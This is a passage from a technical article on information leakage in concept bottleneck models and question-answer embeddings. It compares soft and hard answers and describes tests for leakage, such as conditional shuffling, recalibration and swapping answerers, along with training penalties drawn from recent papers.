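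The opposite approach is to ask about the suspected information directly. In the example, adding the correct answer to "Is the tone colloquial?" raises the variance explained to 62.5% with hard answers about dialogue and 67.0% with soft ones. The gap between soft and hard answers falls from 15.2 points to 4.5, exactly the part due to noise reduction.

Real cases are rarely this clear. An added question can shrink the gap even without leakage if it overlaps with the original questions and corrects their errors, as a second question about dialogue would. The added answer should also come from people, or at least be a hard answer, since a soft answer could introduce a new leak. If the gap doesn't shrink, the answerer may still be leaking something the researcher didn't think to ask about.

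### Comparing with the true answers

The variance explained by a head trained on the true answers is the most that noise reduction alone could achieve, but soft answers can leak information and still explain less than that. In the example, the true answers about dialogue explain 50% of the variance and the soft answers explain 27.7%, so the comparison does not show that most of the gain comes from tone.

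In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) made this test more sensitive by starting with the least relevant concepts. They ranked the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label. They then trained one linear classifier on the true values and another on the predicted ones, adding concepts from the weakest correlation to the strongest. At each step they compared the classifiers' F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false positives.

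For example, suppose the true answers score 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90 with one, two and three questions, and the soft answers score 0.70, 0.75 and 0.85. Comparing the scores with all three questions shows no leakage because the true answers score higher. But the soft answers lead by 0.20 with one question and by 0.15 with two. Debole and colleagues set negative leads to zero, average the leads, and divide by the average gap between the true answers' scores and 1. Here that gives 0.117 / 0.333 = 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1.

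The score sets negative leads to zero, so chance fluctuations count only when they favour the soft answers, and the score can be positive without any leakage. The linear classifiers may also fail to use combinations of true answers that determine the label. An early lead may also reflect information about a later question, which is a leak between questions, but the full set of answers may already contain that information.

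### Changing the answerer

If noise reduction explains the gain from soft answers, the gain should disappear as the answers improve. Suppose the noisy answerer without a leak gives probabilities of 0.99, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01 instead of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. When the label is the true answer, soft answers explain 80.0% of the label's variance and hard answers explain 79.2%, so the gap falls from 9 points to less than 1.

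In the example with both effects, suppose the answerer now detects dialogue perfectly, giving 0.95 or 0.05, but still shifts each probability by 0.05 according to tone. The soft answers then explain 61% of the variance in the response and the hard answers explain 50%, and the 11-point difference is leakage.

Changing the answerer also changes the leak. A larger language model may represent tone in more detail and leak more of it. A more confident model may push every probability so close to 0 or 1 that a linear head can no longer use the leak, though it would still be visible in the logits. The comparison is more convincing if the gap follows the same pattern across several answerers, for both probabilities and logits. The published scores for LLaMA-3 8B and Mistral-7B in QA-Emb can't be used for this because they come from hard answers.

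Swapping answers between separately trained models tests whether joint training has taught an answerer and its head an arbitrary code for passing on the label. If it has, the head should do badly with another answerer's outputs. Probabilities that reflect real uncertainty about the answer should transfer better, because 0.9 means much the same thing in two calibrated models.

One researcher swapped the heads of two joint models trained on bird photographs, using crowdworkers' notes on each photograph instead of attributes assigned to the whole species. Joint models identified about 70% of species correctly, and sequential models about 40%. The two joint models started from the same image network, already trained on a large collection of photographs, but their concept layers and heads started from different random values. Each head worked almost as well with the other model's answers as with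 its own, so the extra information had ended up in a similar form in both models.

Accuracy after a swap did fall when the researcher gave the concept loss a different weight in each model, and it fell further the more the weights differed. Models whose image networks started from random values didn't share the code either, although they were also much less accurate. A successful swap is therefore poor evidence of noise reduction, especially for language models with the same pretraining. A failed swap is also hard to interpret, because two answerers can differ in calibration.

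The same experiments suggest that a related idea, freezing a head that never had a chance to learn the leak, isn't reliable. A sequential head, trained only on a sequential answerer's outputs, did better when given a joint answerer's outputs instead. The joint answerer had apparently conveyed some of the species information through the concepts' existing meanings, by changing when it reported them as present.

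Training a head on answers from two models at once didn't remove the hidden information, perhaps partly because the head could learn a separate code for each model. A small network could identify which model had produced a set of answers 82% to 98% of the time. The extra information also tended to appear in concepts whose true answers hardly vary, so rare properties may be a good place to look for leaks.

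### Recalibrating and rounding to a few levels

In the example with both effects, recalibration turns both 0.95 and 0.85 into 0.9, because colloquial texts are no more likely than other texts to contain dialogue. The other pairs merge in the same way, and the variance explained falls from 27.7% to 17.0%. Rounding to four equal bands, such as 0.75 to 1, has the same effect, provided the head receives the average probability in each band.

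This works because the leak is small and unrelated to the true answer. Neither calibration nor rounding removes the leak in the webbed-feet example, where 0.8 and 0.6 are already calibrated and fall into different bands. Coarse bands can also remove legitimate differences in confidence, so a smaller gap after rounding doesn't prove leakage. It helps to compare results with different numbers of bands. A few bands are usually enough to get most of the benefit of noise reduction, so a gain that appears only with very fine bands may come from leakage.

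### Shuffling among items with the same true answers

A more direct test destroys the leak while leaving the answerer's ordinary mistakes in place. It has three steps:

1. Group the items by their complete list of true answers.
2. Within each group, exchange the soft answers among the items, keeping each item's whole vector together. The labels stay where they are.
3. Refit the head on the shuffled training items and score it on test items shuffled in the same way.

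After the exchange, each item has soft answers that the answerer gave to some other item with the same true answers. They are just as accurate as before, but they no longer contain anything specific to the item except its true answers. The total gain then splits into two parts:

S(soft) − S(hard) = [S(soft) − S(shuffled)] + [S(shuffled) − S(hard)]

Here S is the head's score on test data. The first bracket measures leakage, and the second measures noise reduction. This split follows from the definition of leakage, not from experiments on concept models. Without leakage, any shuffled order within a group is as likely as the original, so shuffling can't change the expected score.

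The table shows the results of the test on three earlier examples. It gives how many bits of information about the label an ideal head could use.

| Example | Soft | Soft, shuffled | Hard | Hard, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy answerer, label equal to the true answer | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Accurate answerer with a signal in its decimals | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answerer that detects quantitative texts instead of mathematics research | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

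In the first row, all the texts in a group have the same label, so shuffling their soft answers changes nothing, and the entire gain of 0.09 bits is noise reduction. In the second row, shuffling separates the decimals from the signal, and the entire gain is leakage.

The third row shows why it is worth shuffling the hard answers too. Here they leak a full bit, so subtracting their ordinary score from the shuffled soft score gives a noise reduction of −1. Comparing the two shuffled scores gives the correct value, 0. Rounding the shuffled soft answers is an easy way to get the shuffled hard ones.

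In the dialogue example, shuffling reduces the variance explained from 27.7% to 16.5%, and hard answers explain 12.5%. By this test, leakage accounts for about 11 points of the gain over hard answers and noise reduction for about 4. The correct figures are 10.7 and 4.5. The test is slightly off because the shuffled probabilities still contain the shifts for tone, which act as extra noise.

### Why the details of the shuffle matter

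Refitting matters because the original head has learned to use the leak. In the dialogue example, the shuffled score is 15.1% with the old weights and 16.5% after refitting, so keeping the old weights overstates the leakage. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) describes another problem with shuffling features without retraining. The shuffle can create combinations that never occur in real data, and a flexible model's predictions for them may be meaningless. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) finds the same weakness in many newer measures of feature importance. Moving whole vectors within groups avoids most of these unrealistic combinations.

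Keeping the vectors whole also preserves the correlation between errors. Suppose the errors on two questions about dialogue have a correlation of 0.78, the figure Liu and colleagues found for language-model judges. Averaging the two answers leaves 89% of the error variance. If a researcher shuffles each answer separately, the errors become independent and averaging leaves only 50%. The shuffled answers would then look better than the real ones, which could hide a leak.

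Shuffling among items with the same *hard* answer needs no human labels, but it can make legitimate confidence look like leakage. For the noisy answerer, which has nothing to leak, it mixes texts scored 0.9 with texts scored 0.6, and the variance explained by a linear head falls from 34% to 18%. It also misses the leak in the answerer that detects quantitative texts, because that answerer's soft and hard answers are identical.

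Soft answers that give no gain over hard ones may still leak, because a leak can work against the legitimate signal. If the answerer in the dialogue example *lowers* its probability by 0.05 for colloquial texts and raises it by the same amount for the others, its soft answers explain 8.2% of the variance, less than the hard ones do. Shuffling raises this to 16.5%.

Also giving the head the true answers solves this problem. In the dialogue example, the true answers alone explain 50.0% of the variance, and adding the soft answers raises this to 52.1% in either direction of the shift. Shuffled soft answers add nothing. With an ideal head and a score in bits, the difference in score between real and shuffled soft answers is exactly I(Y;P|T), the measure of leakage from the previous section.

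Makonnen and colleagues estimate the same quantity by retraining instead of shuffling. According to *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance* (2024), conditional shuffling and retraining without a feature have the same target in the full population. Shuffling has an advantage in small samples because both heads receive the same number of inputs and so, if there is no leakage, have the same opportunity to overfit.

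### The statistics of conditional shuffling

Statisticians call this a test of conditional independence, in this case of whether soft answers and labels are unrelated once the true answers are known. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, describe shuffling within groups as a simple and well-known method when the variable held fixed is categorical. To get a p-value, one shuffles the data *M* times and counts how many shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one:

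*p* = (1 + count) / (1 + *M*)

With 99 shuffles and no shuffled score as high as the real one, *p* is 0.01. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that the version using every permitted shuffle keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level. The proof holds for any score, including one that requires refitting a head for each shuffle, but it assumes that the items are independent draws from one population.

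The test also needs items that share the same true answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues call these matches "clashes" and point out that without any, the only permitted shuffle leaves every item in place. The test then cannot detect a leak. Small groups also weaken the test, because a random shuffle leaves an average of one item per group in place, which is half the items if the groups are pairs. Forcing every pair to swap is better for measuring the size of a leak, but the p-value still needs random shuffles.

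Rare matches are a problem for any method that makes no further assumptions. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2021) proves a limit on the power of every valid test when matches are unlikely, even if the variable held fixed is discrete. This limit is relevant to lists of yes/no answers, which are discrete but will rarely match on all 29 questions.

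One solution is to match items with similar, but not identical, answers. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) studies groups chosen from the data, including pairs of close neighbours. It shows that using pairs reduces power by at most a constant factor if the distribution of the data changes smoothly with the conditioning variable. For question-answer features, this would mean that changing one true answer hardly affects the label or the soft answers, which is doubtful if the question is important.

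Mismatches can look like substantial leakage when there is none. For the noisy answerer with nothing to leak, the variance explained falls from 34% to 22% if 10% of the texts exchange soft answers with a text that has the opposite true answer. Giving the head the true answers reduces this problem, because the head no longer has to infer them from the shuffled soft answers.

Berrett and colleagues instead weight each shuffle by how plausible it is under a model of the soft answers given the true ones. This requires no exact matches, but the model has to be accurate, which is difficult for dozens of related probabilities. Kim and colleagues review a simpler family of tests based on regression. These tests use the true answers to predict the soft answer and the label separately, then check whether the two sets of residuals (the unexplained parts) are correlated. They suit a linear head but can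 miss a leak that has no linear effect.

### A protocol for QA-Emb

A first trial should use film reviews rather than brain data. Benara and colleagues also tested their method on four text-classification datasets, including film reviews, with 25 questions for each. Reviews are separate texts, and five questions would allow only 32 combinations of answers. With 3,200 reviews, each combination would have 100 reviews on average, although some would have far fewer. Each annotator would give 16,000 answers. The researcher could then run the exact shuffling test, with the reviewer's verdict as the label.

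Shuffling is harder to use with the brain data. Neighbouring ten-word snippets share nine words, so their soft answers and errors are similar. Each prediction also combines answers from several snippets and, because blood flow responds slowly, from at least four earlier time points. Two time points therefore match only if their true answers are the same throughout that period. Even if such matches existed, shuffling individual snippets would replace similar neighbouring errors with independent ones, which would average out more than the original errors do.

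The regression method can be adapted to these conditions:

1. **Fix the questions and answerers.** Use the published list of 29 questions, without selecting any further ones on the data that will supply the scores. Test both LLaMA-3 8B and the distilled model, since a shared encoder may leak more.
2. **Collect human answers.** Annotators should see the same ten words as the model and nothing else. At least three people should answer each question, so that the share who say yes can record degrees.
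3. **Separate out the remainder.** Using other stories, learn to predict each soft answer's logit from all 29 human answers, then subtract the prediction.
4. **Break the link with the brain response.** Within each story, slide all the remainders together along the time axis by a large random amount, moving those that run off the end to the beginning. This keeps neighbouring values similar and the 29 remainders aligned with one another.
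5. **Compare refitted heads.** Fit one regression on the human answers and the real remainders, and another on the human answers and the displaced remainders. The difference on stories left out of the fitting estimates leakage.
6. **Estimate noise reduction.** Add the displaced remainders back to the predicted logits and convert the sums to probabilities. Compare a regression on these with one on their rounded versions.

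The sliding step assumes that the remainders behave similarly throughout a story. If the answerer is much less certain in one part, sliding will move some of that uncertainty to parts where the answerer was more certain. Repeating the analysis with several kinds of displacement would show how much this affects the results.

Collecting the human answers would take the most time. The two test stories contain 4,594 snippets, so each annotator would have to give about 133,000 answers to cover 29 questions. Those stories cover only 639 time points, too few to fit and test regressions with hundreds of weights. Adding ten training stories would provide roughly 3,300 more time points and bring the total to about 680,000 answers per annotator. At three seconds each, that is more than 560 hours. Since neighbouring snippets differ by one word at each end, annotators could save much of this time by marking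 only where an answer changes.

A stronger language model could supply most of the answers, and people could check a sample of them. But if both models associate colloquial language with dialogue, the stronger model's mistakes would become part of the "true" answers and hide the leak. The sample should therefore be large enough to check each question separately, especially in texts where a leak seems likely.

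Before interpreting the results, the researcher should check that the test can detect a leak of a relevant size. One way, similar to Makonnen and colleagues' check on synthetic data, is to choose a property that affects the brain response but that none of the 29 questions covers, then add a small amount to the logits whenever that property is present. The estimated leakage should rise with the amount added, and it should stay near zero if the researcher instead adds random errors that depend only on the human answers.

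The researcher should report results for each listener, since soft answers improved the published score for only one of the three, by 0.010. If the test can't detect an artificial leak of that size, a result of zero would be weak evidence about where the original gain came from.

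## Whether hard answers stop leakage, and what they cost

Rounding every answer to yes or no is appealing because measuring leakage properly can take hundreds of hours of annotation. Rounding removes the small signals in the decimals, but a long list of hard answers can still describe an input in great detail, and wrong answers can reveal things that no question covered. Havasi and colleagues write that models with hard concepts avoid leakage. Under Ragkousis and Parbhoo's definition, this is automatically true if "hard concepts" means the model's own rounded answers.

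### How yes/no answers add up

Suppose each text is a point on a circle, and each question is a straight line through the centre, with yes on one side and no on the other. For a text at 50 degrees, the answer for the horizontal line places it between 0 and 180 degrees, and the answer for the vertical line narrows this to between 0 and 90. Lines at 40 and 60 degrees then place it between 40 and 60. Random lines usually narrow the range more slowly, but 100 of them divide the circle into 200 arcs with an average width of 1.8 degrees.

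The same thing happens in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, where a question can act as a flat cut through the space. Plan and Vershynin (2011), in *Dimension reduction by random hyperplane tessellations*, state that a cut through the origin in a random direction separates two points with probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The share of such cuts on which two texts get different answers therefore estimates the angle between their embeddings. *Generic LSH Families for the Angular Distance* (2017) credits Charikar with using these cuts in 2002 to turn vectors into short binary codes.

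Each cut has a one in three chance of separating two texts that are 60 degrees apart. The table uses the lengths of three question lists from earlier sections, but assumes every question is a random cut.

| Number of random cuts | Expected number of different answers | Typical error in the estimated angle |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10 | 16° |
| 674 | 225 | 3.3° |
| 9,614 | 3,205 | 0.9° |

The number of cuts needed to estimate every angle between texts in a collection grows only with the logarithm of the number of texts. By a standard probability bound, about 4,610 cuts are enough to estimate all 50 million angles among 10,000 texts to within 9 degrees, with at least 99% probability. A million texts would need about 6,450 cuts. Plan and Vershynin prove that the required number depends on the effective dimension of the data, which can be much smaller than the length of the embedding. This fits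 Mahinpei and colleagues' warning that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts can capture a lot of information when the data are low-dimensional.

A linear head can use this information. Ridge regression, the head in QA-Emb, depends on its inputs only through the dot products between them. If the answers are coded as 1 and −1, the dot product of two texts' answers, divided by the number of questions, is 1 minus twice the share of questions on which they differ. With enough random cuts, the regression therefore behaves almost as if it were computed from the angles between the original embeddings.

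Real questions differ from random cuts. Cuts through the origin reveal only a point's direction. *Non-Gaussian Hyperplane Tessellations and Robust One-Bit Compressed Sensing* (2018) extends the analysis to shifted cuts, which can also reveal the point's distance from the origin. A question answered no 95% of the time provides at most 0.29 bits, and overlapping questions provide much of the same information. Overlap may also explain why accuracy with random hard concepts levelled off near 78% in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment. Their cuts had only positive weights, so the directions of any two cuts were typically about 41 degrees apart, whereas independent random directions would be close to 90 degrees apart.

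If every hard answer is correct, none of this is leakage in the sense of I(Y;P|T), because the hard answers are the true answers. But it creates a similar problem for anyone interpreting the weights, because a regression with 674 correct answers can combine them to detect a property that none of the questions mentions. Using fewer questions can prevent this, but rounding can't.

### Errors that follow a pattern

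Hard answers leak when the answerer's mistakes depend on something relevant to the label. Suppose formal and colloquial texts are equally common and the true answer to every question is no, but the answerer wrongly says yes 10% of the time for formal texts and 20% for colloquial ones. One answer provides only 0.014 bits of information about tone, and the best guess based on it is right 55% of the time. If the mistakes are independent given the tone, counting the yes answers raises this accuracy to 78% with 29 questions and 92% with 100.

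In practice, a model's mistakes are often correlated, so the signal would grow more slowly. But the bird classifier's hard answers identified the species 72.6% of the time, so a list of rounded answers can carry a lot of information beyond what was asked.

*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tried to prevent leakage by removing the trained head. GPT-4 lists the visible parts and features of each class, and a fixed table of ones and zeros records which concepts belong to which class. A class's score is the sum of the probabilities of its concepts. If cats and dogs have the same concepts, they always get the same score, so the model can't use information hidden in the probabilities to tell them apart.

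However, the method also trains the concept layer to predict the label, and marks a concept as present only if it belongs to the image's class. A concept that belongs to one class can then become a detector for that class, the same problem De Santis and colleagues found in VLG-CBM. The fixed table stops the head from learning a code but doesn't keep label information out of the answers.

### What hard concepts cost in practice

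Havasi and colleagues compared soft and hard models on the bird photographs and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. The hospital task was to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which alerts staff to abnormal vital signs. The researchers defined the 22 concepts themselves, and each one adds points to the score. For example, severe hypotension (very low blood pressure) adds 3 and mild fever adds 1.

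The table gives the percentage of correct labels and the percentage of cases in which the model got every concept right. λ is the weight on the concept loss.

| Model | Birds: label | Birds: all concepts | Hospital: label | Hospital: all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 72.8 | 48.1 | 45.9 | 38.7 |
| Soft, sequential | 73.9 | 46.1 | 47.6 | 38.7 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 82.7 | 47.9 | 48.0 | 35.6 |
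| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 82.1 | 0.1 | 47.9 | 32.1 |
| Hard | 79.5 | 68.0 | 46.6 | 38.7 |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.7 | 81.4 | 48.5 | 41.0 |

The joint model with the smaller λ identified 82.1% of the birds but got every concept right for only one bird in a thousand, so its outputs were clearly useful for something other than indicating the concepts.

The true concepts are complete in both datasets, so leakage from the list as a whole must be zero. An answer can still carry information about other questions, though. Havasi and colleagues instead attribute the shortfall of the ordinary hard models to predicting each concept independently.

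The bird results are a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost by using hard concepts, because the soft and hard models also differed in other ways. The soft models had a linear head, while the hard ones had a two-layer network. The soft models trained for 60 passes through the data, the ordinary hard model for 150, and the hard model that predicts concepts in sequence for 200. The soft independent and ordinary hard answerers both learn only from the true concepts, so they should be about equally accurate, as they were on the hospital data. On the birds, the soft independent answerer got 48.1% of the lists right and the ordinary hard one got 68.0%. The longer training probably explains much of that difference.

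The hospital comparison is fairer because all the models had two-layer heads and were trained for 20 passes. There, the ordinary hard model was 1.0 percentage point less accurate than the sequential soft model and 1.4 points less accurate than the best joint models. Predicting the concepts one after another more than made up the difference.

In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) trained their own versions and got a different ranking on the birds. With joint training, the soft model identified species with 70.8% accuracy and the hard one with 65.0%. The hard model did slightly better with independent training, at 64.4% to 63.9%. This hard independent model was 15 points less accurate than Havasi and colleagues' hard model, so differences in training can matter more than the choice between soft and hard answers.

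### Why these hard models still use confidence

In Havasi and colleagues' paper, "hard" describes the inputs the head accepts and doesn't mean that the model rounds each answer. For a new input, the model samples 200 combinations of answers from the answerer's probabilities and averages the head's predictions over them. It therefore still uses the answerer's confidence, and a model that rounded each answer might do worse.

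This design stops the head from learning a code, but a leak can still affect the prediction. In the earlier example of a voxel that responds to dialogue and tone, a head fitted to the soft answers explained 27.7% of the variance. A head trained on the true answers and then given the same soft answers would explain 26.5%, because the answerer's shift for tone happens to push the predictions in the right direction. If the shift ran the other way, this second head would explain only 6.5%. With many questions, the gap between the two heads would grow, since only a head fitted to soft answers can learn to combine them to isolate tone.

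### Predicting concepts in sequence

Suppose a patient has a fever, but the answerer can't tell whether it is mild, which adds 1 point to the score, or severe, which adds 3. It gives each a probability of 0.5. If the model draws the two answers independently, it gets both fevers a quarter of the time, for a score of 4, and neither a quarter of the time, for a score of 0. Half of its predictions therefore use impossible combinations.

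Havasi and colleagues' sequential design (which they call autoregressive) predicts each concept from the input and all the concepts already predicted:

p(c₁, …, c_K | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(c_K | x, c₁, …, c_K₋₁)

In the example, the model first draws an answer for mild fever. If the answer is yes, the probability of severe fever drops to 0, and if no, that probability rises to 1. The only possible scores are then 1 and 3.

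Corrections take an extra step because a person may correct a concept that comes late in the sequence. The model draws the uncorrected concepts, then weights each combination by the probability it would have assigned to the corrected answers. If a doctor confirms severe fever, combinations that include mild fever get a weight of 0, so the correction also changes the earlier answer about mild fever.

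The sequential hard model responded best to corrections on both datasets. Soft models with sequential or joint training got worse as corrections replaced their probabilities, and still made mistakes when given every true concept. Training the hard model took more computation, with one pass taking 173 seconds instead of 27 on the hospital data and 83 instead of 51 on the bird data.

### A side channel for missing concepts

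Better modelling of the listed concepts can't supply information that the list leaves out. To supply it, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unnamed yes/no variables, 20 for the hospital data and 100 for the bird data. The model learns to predict the listed concepts accurately and to set the unnamed variables so that they help predict the label.

Users can turn off the side channel, in which case a small network estimates the unnamed variables from the known concepts alone and the model averages its predictions over those estimates. In tests with some concepts removed, the model matched the soft joint model's accuracy when the channel was on and performed like a hard model without a side channel when it was off. The channel therefore added about as much accuracy as the soft model gained over the hard one, but this doesn't prove that both used the same information.

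On the hospital data, corrections worked as well as in a model trained on the complete list, but on the bird data they worked less well when the model had only one or two groups of concepts. The side channel keeps the extra information apart from the named answers, as the defence of benign leakage also requires, but it doesn't eliminate leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga counts such channels as a direct route for leakage, and Verghese and colleagues found that partial corrections often do some harm in models with an unnamed channel.

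This separation makes it possible to estimate how complete a question set is. Havasi and colleagues define a completeness score as

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

The numerator is the information about the label in the true concepts c, and the denominator is the label information in c and the input x together. A score of 1 means x adds no label information beyond what c contains, and a score of 0 means c contains none.

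Estimating the score requires the label's uncertainty and the head's average log loss with the side channel on and off. Suppose the label is one of four equally common species, so its uncertainty is 2 bits, and the loss is 0.2 bits with the channel on and 1.1 bits with it off. The score is (2 − 1.1) / (2 − 0.2) = 0.5, so the questions cover half of the relevant information. If poor training raised the loss with the channel on to 0.6 bits, the score would rise to 0.64 even though the questions were no better. A high score is therefore convincing only if the full model predicts the label well.

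On the birds, the score reached 1 while predictions from the true concepts were still getting more accurate. Havasi and colleagues explain that a true concept can include information that the photograph lacks. For example, the recorded belly colour might distinguish two species even if the belly isn't visible.

### Penalties on what a soft answer can hold

Another approach keeps the answers soft but penalises the extra information in them during training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) proposes Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models, which penalise I(P;X|T), the information that a soft answer P contains about the input X beyond the true answer T. Leakage about any label is at most this large, because the answerer computes P from X, so reducing the penalty to zero would eliminate leakage from each answer.

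Since this quantity is hard to calculate, training uses an upper bound. The model adds random noise to each output *z*ⱼ and minimises

label loss + β × concept loss + γ × Σⱼ KL( p(*z*ⱼ|x) ‖ q(*z*ⱼ|cⱼ) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it compares the distribution of an output given the input with a distribution that depends only on the true answer. If both distributions are normal with variance σ², the divergence equals the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ².

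The two texts without dialogue had logits of −1.4 (the grumbling sentence) and −3.9 (the weather). If the target for no is −3 and σ is 1, their penalties are 1.28 and 0.41. Training pulls both logits towards −3, and the noise makes any remaining difference harder to use.

The penalty also discourages legitimate confidence. The noisy answerer that gives 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 leaks nothing, yet its soft answers carry 1.72 bits of information about the input beyond the true answer. Even its hard answers carry 0.81 bits, because its mistakes depend on the text. Label accuracy fell as Almudévar and colleagues increased the weight on the penalty. That drop may come partly from removing leakage, as intended, and partly from losing useful confidence.

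Galliamov and colleagues use a different objective. If E is the model's internal embedding of the input, training tries to maximise

I(E;P) + I(P;Y) − β I(X;P)

The last term penalises all the information that the answers hold about the input, including what the questions ask for. The middle term rewards information about the label wherever it comes from. With β at 0.5, the value in their experiments, one leaked bit about the label increases the reward by 1 and the penalty by only 0.5. The formula therefore discourages irrelevant detail but can reward leakage about the label. In practice, training also compares each predicted concept with the true one, which discourages such leakage.

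These bird results are for the version of the penalty that estimates I(X;P) directly, one of two versions tested. The impurity score is another measure of interconcept leakage, so lower is better.

| Model | Species accuracy, without → with penalty | Impurity, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 70.8% → 72.6% | 4.69 → 2.00 |
| Hard, joint | 65.0% → 65.5% | 4.31 → 2.56 |
| Hard, independent | 64.4% → 69.1% | 3.77 → 3.69 |
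| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 76.1% → 77.4% | 3.90 → 2.72 |

Without the penalty, the hard models had impurity scores almost as high as the soft model, which is further evidence that hard concepts don't guarantee purity. But the score measures information about other concepts, so it can't show how much information about the label leaks.

The penalty did not reduce accuracy on the bird dataset. On a set of animal photographs, accuracy changed by between -1.3 and +0.3 percentage points across all models and both versions. On a third dataset, of everyday objects and animals, the soft joint model gained 5 to 6 points.

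Whether compression caused these gains is less clear. The hard independent model gained 4.7 points on the birds while its impurity barely changed, and a comparison of six values of β was inconclusive. Galliamov and colleagues also found that ordinary concept bottleneck models compressed the input more than the penalised versions. They suggest that the ordinary models discard useful information along with the noise.

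### Remedies for a language model that cannot be retrained

Both penalties work by changing the answerer's weights, so they don't suit a language model that researchers can use but not train. They could still apply to a distilled answerer such as the RoBERTa model in QA-Emb. However, that model learns from LLaMA-3 8B's answers, so the penalties would use those answers as ground truth and preserve any systematic mistakes in them.

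Rounding works with any answerer and needs no human answers if the threshold is fixed at 0.5. Choosing thresholds by how well they predict the label is riskier. In the example of a signal hidden in the decimals, a threshold of 0.5 removes the signal, but one of 0.9 would let part of it through. It is therefore safer to adjust the threshold using human answers to the question.

If researchers have human answers for a sample of texts, they can also train the head on those answers and keep its weights fixed when they switch to the model's answers. This keeps the benefit of soft answers and prevents the head from learning a code, though a leak can still shift its predictions. A linear head can take calibrated probabilities directly, without sampling combinations of answers. For other heads, the language model could answer the questions in sequence, with its earlier answers in the prompt. For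 29 questions and 200 combinations, this would take 5,800 calls per text instead of 29.

A side channel is easier to add because an ordinary text embedding can serve as one. Researchers could first fit the head to the hard answers, then use the embedding to predict only what remains. The first score would measure the hard answers alone, including any leakage through their mistakes, and the improvement from adding the embedding would show how much they miss.

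Limiting the number of questions behind each decision also requires no retraining. Wang and Paschke arrange the classes in a tree, and each branching point uses its own small set of concepts. They argue that each of the *m* branching points would need about as many random concepts as a whole single-layer model to preserve the class distinctions, so the tree would need about *m* times as many in total. Random concepts are therefore much less useful in the tree when the total number is the same. A tree suits classification better than predicting a voxel's response, which has no classes to arrange. For voxels, the equivalent is a short list like QA-Emb's 29 questions, preferably chosen on different data from those used to fit the regression.
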